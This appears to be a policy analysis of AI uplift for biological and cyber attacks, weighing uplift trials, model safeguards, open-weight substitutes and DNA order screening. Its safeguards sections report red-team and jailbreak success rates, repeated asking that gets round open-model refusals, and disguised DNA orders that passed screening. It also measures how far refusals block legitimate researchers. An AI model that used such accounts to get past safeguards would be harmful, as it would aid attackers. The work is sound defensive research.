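Researchers recruit people without specialist training and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups get the same tasks and time. Where possible, assessors mark the results without knowing who had AI. The internet-only control group is essential because a novice who writes a good plan with a chatbot might have done just as well with a search engine.

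AI safety researchers use "uplift" mainly for abilities that could create risk, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the concept covers beneficial gains too. A trial in which novices learn laboratory skills therefore also indicates what students would lose if a company restricted the model.

The researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Turning them off lets the researchers measure what the model could contribute to an attack. If the safeguards stay on, the trial measures what an ordinary user would get, but a small effect could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the safeguards worked.

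### Written problems and attack plans

The largest effects so far come from work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems in biology and virology, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI got about 17% right, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63–6.87), is an odds ratio, and their share of correct answers was about 3.4 times as high.

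Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had at most 30 minutes per question.

The trial had 57 participants but is smaller than that suggests, because ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions and the other 47 typically did one coding task each. AI made no clear difference on one long virology exercise, where scores averaged 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. If so, AI helps partly by finding the right source, which a persistent attacker might manage without it.

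The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported in 2025 that non-experts with AI had almost five times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet.

People with more training may gain even more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that someone with basic university biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better than a novice. In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on written exercises, compared with 0.37 for those without it, though even the best plans were not fully workable.

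Trials of attack planning have found no clear evidence that AI helps. In 2024, RAND compared 15 small teams planning a biological attack and found no significant difference between those with AI and those without. That year OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 biologists and students and found that it improved their performance only slightly, which could have been due to chance. Both studies used models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

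*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger planning study by Amazon and a research firm. The researchers asked 527 people with little scientific training to plan fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first three cases, participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped with.

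AI produced what the researchers call material uplift only for radiological weapons, and it produced the least uplift for biological ones. Several expert panels estimated each plan's chance of success. For AI-assisted biological plans, the lowest panel average was a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, compared with 21% for radiological ones.

These results depend on a strict definition of material improvement. The improvement had to be statistically significant and amount to at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a new plan with AI and when they revised an existing one. A model that greatly helped beginners but did little for people who already had a plan would fail that test. In the chemical exercise, for example, AI improved the practical side of existing plans but not the science. The biology finding therefore shows only that this model's effect was below the threshold,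 and does not rule out a smaller effect.

Amazon then trained the model to resist the radiological requests and updated its content filters. When researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This result is more useful than a refusal rate because it measures how much help people could still get, but some uplift could remain below the thresholds.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

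Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. The largest test of practical skills comes from Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The volunteers could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

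Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Staff taught them to work safely but not how to do the tasks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, especially growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it (p = 0.059). The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

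The trial could reveal little about the whole process because so few people finished the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The biosecurity experts, virologists and skilled forecasters surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, also overestimated how well the novices would do.

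Modest improvements in each task could still compound. If each of the three core tasks became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and these gains multiplied, completing all three would be 2.9 times as likely. That is just outside the trial's interval for the full sequence, so the gains probably did not multiply this way, but nine successes are too few to be sure.

| Trial | People | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
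|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written and coding problems | 57 | About 17% correct | About 5% correct | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Planning a biological attack | 139 | No material uplift | – | – |
| Three core laboratory tasks | 153 | 5.2% succeeded | 6.6% succeeded | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | 153 | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

### Why good answers did not lead to success in the laboratory

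METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes in a commentary on Active Site's trial that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write the test questions and include the technical details a model needs, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. It is also easier to show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean in a video than in text. And the volunteers did not make full use of the models; for example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

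*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, attributes more of the failure to the models. It examined the AI group's chats and laboratory notebooks for a task that involved joining pieces of DNA. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded. The original data had suggested that 56 of the 60 people who ordered materials chose the right pieces and that most then failed at the lab work, but many had ordered several pieces and used the wrong ones.

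Of the participants who chose correctly, 41% succeeded, so lack of manual skill may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed. The others would probably have succeeded less often even if they had chosen correctly, because those who did may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, which suggests that a new trial could find greater uplift.

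Jia, Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio also doubt that inexperience is much protection. They argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

Newer models have overtaken all those that Active Site tested. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI models alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test. By November 2026, the best downloadable models scored about 59% on the same test, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), though the comparison is approximate because the two teams ran the test separately. Models have also improved at practical work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a test of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. GPT-6 Astra did better than an earlier OpenAI model but still had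 weaknesses.

Anthropic judges that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This judgment does not come from a laboratory trial, but the Active Site estimate of 1.42 is probably too low for the models available at the end of 2026.

### Filtering training data

If AI can give attackers substantial help, it matters how much of that help each safeguard removes. The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is to filter dangerous material out of the data before training. Attackers can then get less dangerous information from the model even if someone removes its other safeguards.

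*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested data filtering by training several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The models trained on filtered data showed much less knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, with no measurable loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the models, and those trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with other safeguards.

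The models in that study had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable systems. A larger model might infer some of the filtered knowledge from the general science left in its training data. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, so an attacker with a search tool might regain some of the help that filtering removed. Filtering also affects legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers. A company can lift a refusal for them, but it cannot restore knowledge the model never learned.

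Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that filtering appears more robust than removing knowledge after training, which others can easily undo. Not all developers use it this way. Reflection AI filtered out personal data and sexual material before releasing its open-weight model Beam in November 2026, but left filters for specific dangers to future models.

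### Refusal training

Developers also train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests. They give the model examples of harmful requests and of harmless ones that look suspicious, then reward it for refusing the first kind and answering the second. After training, this safeguard costs almost nothing to run because no additional program has to check the conversation.

In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones, leaving 18.5% unanswered. Dividing 88.9 by 18.5 gives a Targetedness Ratio of about 4.8, far below the 45 of the hypothetical narrow filter in the earlier example. Beam may leave a smaller share of harmless requests unanswered in ordinary use, because tests of unnecessary refusals often use questions that look more suspicious than most everyday ones. The figures also average over many kinds of harm, so they don't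 measure how Beam handles questions about biological weapons.

Developers can easily make a model safer if they accept more unnecessary refusals. During one stage of training, Beam's safety model became 8.3% better at refusing harmful requests but 10.5% worse at answering harmless ones. A later stage combined it with a model trained for general ability, which reversed about half of the improvement on harmful requests and most of the decline on harmless ones. A more capable model can reduce this tradeoff. When Reflection AI made the safety model five times larger without changing its training, unnecessary refusals fell by almost half, while performance on harmful requests worsened by only 3.1%.

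Independent studies have found mixed results on how much refusals hinder people. In the trial of written problems, 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety measures hardly reduced dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because ordinary biologists also ask many of the questions in the trial, and the developers may never have meant to block them.

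RAND researchers met much more resistance when they asked seven leading models to choose and operate specialised biology software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closed models frequently blocked the work, particularly when it involved proteins from viruses. The tasks in the two studies differed too much to show whether safeguards had become stricter. Because RAND's researchers were legitimate users, each refusal also hindered research.

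### Classifiers

The filters that check requests and answers are separate AI models called classifiers. They can block harmful exchanges when the chatbot fails to refuse, and companies can update them without retraining the chatbot.

Anthropic published the first large test in early 2025, which used 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get prohibited information about weapons. Classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by about 24%. A year later, Anthropic described a redesigned system that increased computation by about 1% and refused about 0.05% of harmless requests.

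Attempts by skilled people are a harder test than computer-generated ones. In more than 3,000 hours of testing an early version of the classifiers, outsiders found no single method that worked for all the prohibited questions, but that version also refused far too many harmless ones. When Anthropic put a more practical version online as a public challenge in February 2025, 4 of the 339 participants got past every level within about a week.

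The UK AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so now takes longer. Between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. That delay would not stop a committed attacker with the same skills, but most novices would need much longer, giving the AI company a chance to notice them.

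Safeguards with a low average refusal rate can still heavily burden a few users. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes will probably never trigger a biology classifier, while a virologist may do so every day. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes flagged requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic puts the rate at under 5%, according to the newsletter Natural 20, which also reports that the company keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

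Two months after the release, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had therefore decided it could do without most of the earlier interruptions, which had affected people with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result or what a symptom might mean.

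Passing a request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it, but an attacker whom the classifier catches can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 will give under its own safeguards. In tests of hacking skills, Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers caught the relevant requests, so they removed only the newer model's advantage. In the formula for total deaths, the weaker model is a substitute supplied by the same company, and h depends on the gap between the two models.

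### Vetted access

Stricter classifiers increase some professionals' need for a way around them. Anthropic therefore offers the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can pay to use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was initially available only to selected partners, according to the news summary *Behold Mythos!*. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other subjects. Anthropic continued the arrangement in September 2026, when it limited the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small number of vetted organisations, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

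Vetting users can reduce how many harmless requests a restriction blocks without weakening it for everyone else. Suppose that a strict classifier blocks 95% of malicious requests and 20% of harmless ones from biologists. If a company verified four fifths of those biologists and exempted them, the classifier would block 4% of the group's harmless requests instead of 20%. It would still block 95% of malicious requests from unverified users.

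The remaining fifth would probably include students, independent researchers, people at small institutions and scientists in countries where the company does not operate. Vetting also takes staff time, and approved users have to keep their accounts secure, because a stolen approved account would be much more useful to an attacker than a stolen ordinary one.

Testing how well vetting keeps attackers out is harder than testing a classifier. A tester can send a classifier thousands of requests in a day, but each test of vetting requires a plausible applicant with an employer. The evidence on vetting comes mostly from individual cases and is not very reassuring. For example, five groups of biologists evaded Anthropic's much simpler check on which country they were in.

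| Restriction | Main test | Result against misuse | Cost to legitimate users | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Models with about 7 billion parameters | Much less dangerous knowledge; over ten times as resistant to retraining as other methods | No loss in unrelated subjects, but specialists lose the knowledge too | Under 1% of training |
| Refusal training | Beam, many kinds of harm | 88.9% of harmful requests refused or redirected | 18.5% of harmless requests not answered | Almost none |
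| Classifiers, 2025 version | 10,000 computer-generated attempts | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | Refusals up 0.38 percentage points | About 24% more computing |
| Vetted access | Mostly cases, not trials | Unknown | Delay, and exclusion of people without a recognised employer | Staff time for checks |

### From blocked requests to blocked attackers

None of these percentages equals c, the share of attempted attacks that a safeguard stops. Most tests count requests, but an attacker can make many requests and needs only enough of them to succeed.

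Bengio and colleagues report that skilled testers given ten tries to get round a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time. A safeguard that blocked 93% of single tries would produce that result if each try had the same independent chance of success. A company could truthfully report blocking 93% of tries, while c would be about 0.5 for someone willing to try ten times. If the company banned each user after three blocked requests, about 20% of such users would get through and c would rise to 0.8, provided that they could not open new accounts.

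Attempts are not really independent, because a method that works once often works again and can spread to other users, so c can be high for months and then fall suddenly. Companies therefore have to keep looking for weaknesses after release and fix them quickly.

Combining safeguards helps, but less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Refusal training that stopped 89% of malicious requests and a classifier that stopped 95% would together let through about 0.6% if their failures were independent. But the requests that get past the first safeguard are likely to come from the most skilled users, who also have the best chance of getting past the second.

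Clymer and colleagues propose a better way to estimate c. Testers try to get a representative set of dangerous requests past the safeguards, and the company records how many each tester completes per hour. It then adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans. If getting enough help took 200 hours, and 80% of would-be attackers would give up before then, c would be 0.8. The same safeguard would have a much lower c against an organised group willing to spend years.

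The uplift trials help estimate h, which, for a blocked attacker who falls back on the internet, is the chance of success with the internet divided by the chance with AI. The pooled laboratory estimate of 1.42 implies an h of 0.70. If every attacker would otherwise have used AI, and safeguards block 90% of them but all of those carry on with the internet alone, expected harm would fall by 0.9 × (1 − 0.70), or 27%. The threefold difference in correct answers on the written problems would instead imply an h of 0.29 and a 64% fall in expected harm.

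The uncertainty is larger than the gap between 27% and 64%. The interval around the laboratory estimate alone would allow anything from a 56% fall in harm to a 32% rise, and a rise would mean that the 2025 models had made novices worse at laboratory work. The calculation also assumes that success at a trial's tasks predicts success in an attack.

That assumption could be wrong in either direction. Active Site gave its volunteers a fully equipped laboratory and materials, so they never had to obtain either without attracting attention. They did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a complete project or carry out an attack. These omissions make an attack look easier than it would be. On the other hand, the volunteers had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. An attacker could take years, recruit someone with training and switch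 to a better model when one came out.

Volunteers also had no reason to fear arrest, which might make a real attacker avoid a monitored chatbot altogether, but they had less reason than attackers to persist after a failed experiment. Tests of safeguards usually end when the model refuses, so they don't estimate r, the share of blocked users who go elsewhere.

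## Where blocked users of AI go instead

When a chatbot refuses, the user can try another company's chatbot, download an open-weight model, buy access to a closed model from a reseller, or go back to search engines and textbooks. The share of blocked users who do one of these is r, and the harm they can still do, relative to what the restricted model would have allowed, is h. Most of the evidence comes from hacking, because hackers attack often enough for governments to notice changes in their methods.

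### What each substitute offers

Another company's chatbot is the easiest substitute to reach, but it may have similar safeguards. Resellers sell access to accounts they have opened or stolen. This gets around bans and identity checks because the AI company never learns who the buyer is, but the buyer's requests still pass through the company's computers and therefore its classifiers. An open-weight model running on the attacker's own machines avoids both bans and classifiers, but it is usually less capable than the best closed models. Search engines and textbooks are the weakest substitute. The pooled laboratory estimate from Active Site's trial implied an h of 0.70 for them.

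Attackers don't always choose the option with the least monitoring. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria plan attacks with AI, mostly closed models. This is only one group, but its choice suggests that convenience or quality sometimes matters more to attackers than privacy. Attackers who still get useful answers from a closed model also have no reason to stop using it.

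### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that did as well as a given open one, then counting the time between them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 with a general index of ability. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows every day until a better open model appears.

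The research group Epoch AI publishes its own general index, and its *Open-weight models* lists the group's estimates since 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gives a separate estimate for hacking. Two government bodies have tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

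| Estimate by | Ability | Date | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | General | July 2026 | About 6 |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 for the best model, 6 for the best American one |
| CAISI | Hacking | July 2026 | About 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |

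The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes by accident, so the larger figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar tasks. All the estimates leave out unreleased models, but this doesn't matter here because a blocked user could not have used them.

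It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI put the gap in hacking at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its tests show a narrowing. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly.

A gap in months is also a poor guide to h, because closed models sometimes improve a great deal in a few months. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when it came out. But in a joint British and American test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the test's most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models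 achieved it in 20 on average with their safeguards off.

That advantage did not last. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model could complete the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same, while the models anyone can download had become better at hacking.

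None of these estimates is specific to biology. CAISI's science results suggest that a blocked user who switched to GLM-5.2 would lose less capability in biology than in hacking. On olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79% to 83% for three leading closed models, and each score was uncertain by about 3 points. On the test of turning security flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and the closed models scored 38% to 57%. But solving olympiad problems is very different from troubleshooting a failed experiment, so the comparison is rough.

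The earlier estimate that safeguards blocking 90% of attackers would reduce expected harm by 27% assumed that the blocked attackers would fall back on the internet. If they all switch instead to an open model offering 80% of the closed model's extra help, h rises from 0.70 to 0.94, and expected harm falls by only about 5%. The 80% is a guess, but any figure near it would remove most of the safeguards' benefit.

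### Why nobody can recall a released model

People can copy a model's weights, share them and run them on private machines, so, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, a developer can never withdraw them. The developer of a closed model can fix a weak safeguard for every user at once, but when the developer of an open model releases a better-protected version, an attacker can keep using the old one.

The safeguards that come with the model files are weak even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused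 some of AISI's tasks but complied when asked again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking at all, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These results apply to the models as their developers released them. Because users can remove the safeguards, a better refusal rate would mainly slow down people who lack the skill to remove them or don't know where to find an altered copy.

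Some developers have started to restrict models before release. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the hacking risk. Moonshot went further by removing material about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and practice tasks, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company said it did not want to release a model that pushed hacking ability beyond what already existed.

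Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched June's best closed model in AISI's test. It might have done better without the filtering, so the result doesn't show that filtering failed. But Moonshot kept the model's general programming skills, and those may be enough for much of the work. Z.ai's experience supports this, since the model it built to be better at programming was also very good at finding security flaws. Biology may be easier to filter, because fewer ordinary users need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses than need to write code.

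### How copying and chip controls change the gap

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It lets a company that is behind catch up for less than it would cost to develop the same abilities from scratch. Better models from the leading companies can therefore also improve the substitutes that blocked users turn to, even if those companies never release any weights.

However, a model distilled from a stronger one can learn only from the answers the stronger model gives. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in hacking. Closed models possibly refuse much of this work, which would leave little to copy. If so, a safeguard on a closed model also weakens the open models that people train on its answers. A count of blocked requests would not include this benefit, and nobody has measured it.

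Chip controls act more slowly on the gap between the leading models and their substitutes. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With fewer chips, Chinese companies can train fewer large models and serve fewer customers. Yet they have stayed within months of the leaders, so the controls have not kept capable substitutes away for long. The controls also don't stop someone in another country from running an already public model on rented computers.

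American companies also publish weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index, was 177 days behind. If no Chinese company had published weights, blocked users would have faced a gap of about six months instead of three, assuming Ergo didn't depend on Chinese models. Export policy alone can therefore delay blocked users by at most a few months. China has proposed its own export controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding security flaws. If officials applied them to downloadable models, the controls would cover the developers that American rules can't reach.

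### AI-assisted cybercrime in 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to the agency, attackers were using software that security teams had designed to test their own defences (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The software lets AI agents carry out many steps of an attack by themselves, and attackers combined it with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. These attacks were faster and more thorough than human ones, but easier to detect.

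This is the clearest sign so far that attackers use the substitutes. They regularly use two of the routes around a closed model's safeguards across many sectors, so a policy that assumed blocked hackers would give up would be badly wrong.

This doesn't show that safeguards displaced anyone, though. Some of the attackers may have switched after a closed model refused them, but others may have started with open models because they are cheaper. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. A hacker who picks the cheapest tool would choose an open model even if closed ones had no safeguards. Only people who switched after a refusal count towards r, and the NCSC gave no separate figures for them.

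The total number of attacks is also uncertain. Experienced hackers may have handed AI work they once did themselves, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without increasing attacks overall. In early November, three weeks before the NCSC's warning, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering. Nobody knows how many would-be hackers gave up after an AI refused to help them.

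A comparison group would help with all of this. An AI company could tighten its filters for a random half of its suspicious accounts, and investigators could look for attacks linked to each half. This would raise an ethical problem, because the company would be leaving weaker filters on people it suspected. Release dates offer a natural experiment instead. Until Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, anyone using the model had to go through a service the company could monitor. Researchers could compare attacks before and after the weights came out, although a single release in a year of rapid change would provide only weak evidence.

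The attacks are some evidence about h. According to the NCSC, attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and basic security measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks. Such attacks don't require the best model available, so the closed models' lead hardly matters. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a harder task. Security fixes for Firefox appear in public before users receive the update. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 used those fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A closed model might have built them faster, but an attack built with an open model does the victim just as much harm.

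For ordinary cybercrime, then, h is probably close to 1 and restricting closed models prevents little. Restrictions can prevent more when only the newest models can carry out an attack, but that advantage disappears within months. The NCSC advised organisations to improve their own security. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, so motives don't look like an easier target.

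### Materials, equipment and skill in biology

A hacker with a capable model and an internet connection has most of what an attack requires, but someone who wants to release a pathogen needs much more. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) lists synthetic DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and judges that AI has not yet removed those barriers. He says the next danger sign would be proof that AI had greatly reduced the need for hands-on experience. SecureBio's researchers already doubt that inexperience is much of an obstacle, which makes control of the materials more important.

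A chatbot's refusal is no harder to get around in biology than in hacking, because a blocked user can download the same open models. The difference is that a biological attacker needs several things besides information, and a defender can restrict those.

RAND published a plan to counter AI-aided bioweapons in August 2026. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises the plan's nine measures, which cover only attacks at least about ten times as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic. RAND sorted attackers into six types and found that those who are easiest to block are often hardest to deter. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker with little training, but it will mostly fail against a state, which can make its own materials but has more to lose from retaliation.

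Deterrence, one of the plan's four kinds of measure, influences the decision to attack, so it is closer to reducing intent than to restricting means. Even public health preparation can deter, because a government weighing the consequences would find an attack less attractive if vaccines would quickly contain it. Such preparation would matter less to someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who does not weigh consequences in that way.

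Steph Guerra, who led the RAND work, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Guerra would also limit the most dangerous biological datasets to legitimate scientists. That would make it harder for anyone else to train a specialised open model on them, but only if the limits were in place before the data spread. It would also slow research, since biologists are used to sharing data freely.

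RAND expects the hardest measures in its plan to take more than four years to build, and several would be weaker if the United States acted alone. Meanwhile, open-weight models catch up with today's best closed models in well under a year.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy custom DNA from companies that make it. A company that screens orders compares each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones. If a sequence matches, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want it. The company can then ship the order, ask for more evidence, refuse or tell the authorities. Most customers never notice the screening, because few ordinary experiments involve anything on the list.

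Screening has done badly in at least one serious audit. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that, with the FBI's approval, they had sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 had shipped them. Against a buyer who knew how to disguise a request, c was therefore about 0.05. The pieces were harmless by themselves, and turning them into a virus would have taken considerable skill, but the audit showed that many suppliers were screening poorly or not at all.

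AI creates another weakness in screening, because protein-design software can propose a sequence that works like a known toxin but looks different from anything on the list. In 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues showed that existing screening tools missed many such designs. They then helped the toolmakers close most of the gap, though the updated tools still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. Suppliers could install the update immediately, whereas AI developers can't fix copies of a model that other people hold.

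Legal requirements for screening are patchier than the screening technology. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework told researchers with government funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline. A bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not advanced since January when Panjabi wrote in October 2026. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory, but the European Parliament and national governments must agree to it before it can take effect.

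Voluntary screening has the same flaw as fitting steering locks only to new cars. An attacker needs to find just one supplier that doesn't screen. Even if every supplier screened, and each had a 90% chance of catching a disguised order, an attacker who tried five of them would have a 41% chance of getting the DNA from at least one, assuming their checks were independent. If the first supplier to catch the order alerted the police and the other suppliers, the attacker would get only one try, and the chance of success would fall to 10%. RAND recommends a similar system on a larger scale, in which AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs.

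Some laboratories can make DNA on benchtop machines instead of buying it from a supplier, and some keep dangerous organisms in their freezers. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how laboratories can track dangerous materials and limit which staff can reach them. These controls matter most for insiders, whom order screening would miss. The paper also proposes containment standards for automated laboratories, with rules on when an experiment must stop for human review. It would also make biosafety certification a condition of access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities.

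Even with these gaps, a physical bottleneck should have fewer substitutes than an AI model. Unlike a developer who has published weights, a DNA company can refuse each new order, and it needs a name and address to deliver one. There are also far fewer DNA companies to regulate than people who can copy a file. Benchtop DNA synthesizers could weaken the bottleneck if they became cheap and capable enough for an attacker to make long sequences at home, unless their makers built in screening.

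### Predicting displacement in hacking and biology

Displacement was worst in the earlier cases where a supplier profited from a replacement, the user had time to plan, and the substitute was at least as harmful as the original. The table applies these predictors to three people, and its entries are judgements.

| | Hacker whom a chatbot refuses | Bioweapon maker whom a chatbot refuses | Bioweapon maker whom a DNA supplier refuses |
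|---|---|---|---|
| Does a supplier profit from a replacement? | Yes, resellers do | Not from attackers, but companies release open models for other users | Hardly, because attackers are few and the legal risk is high |
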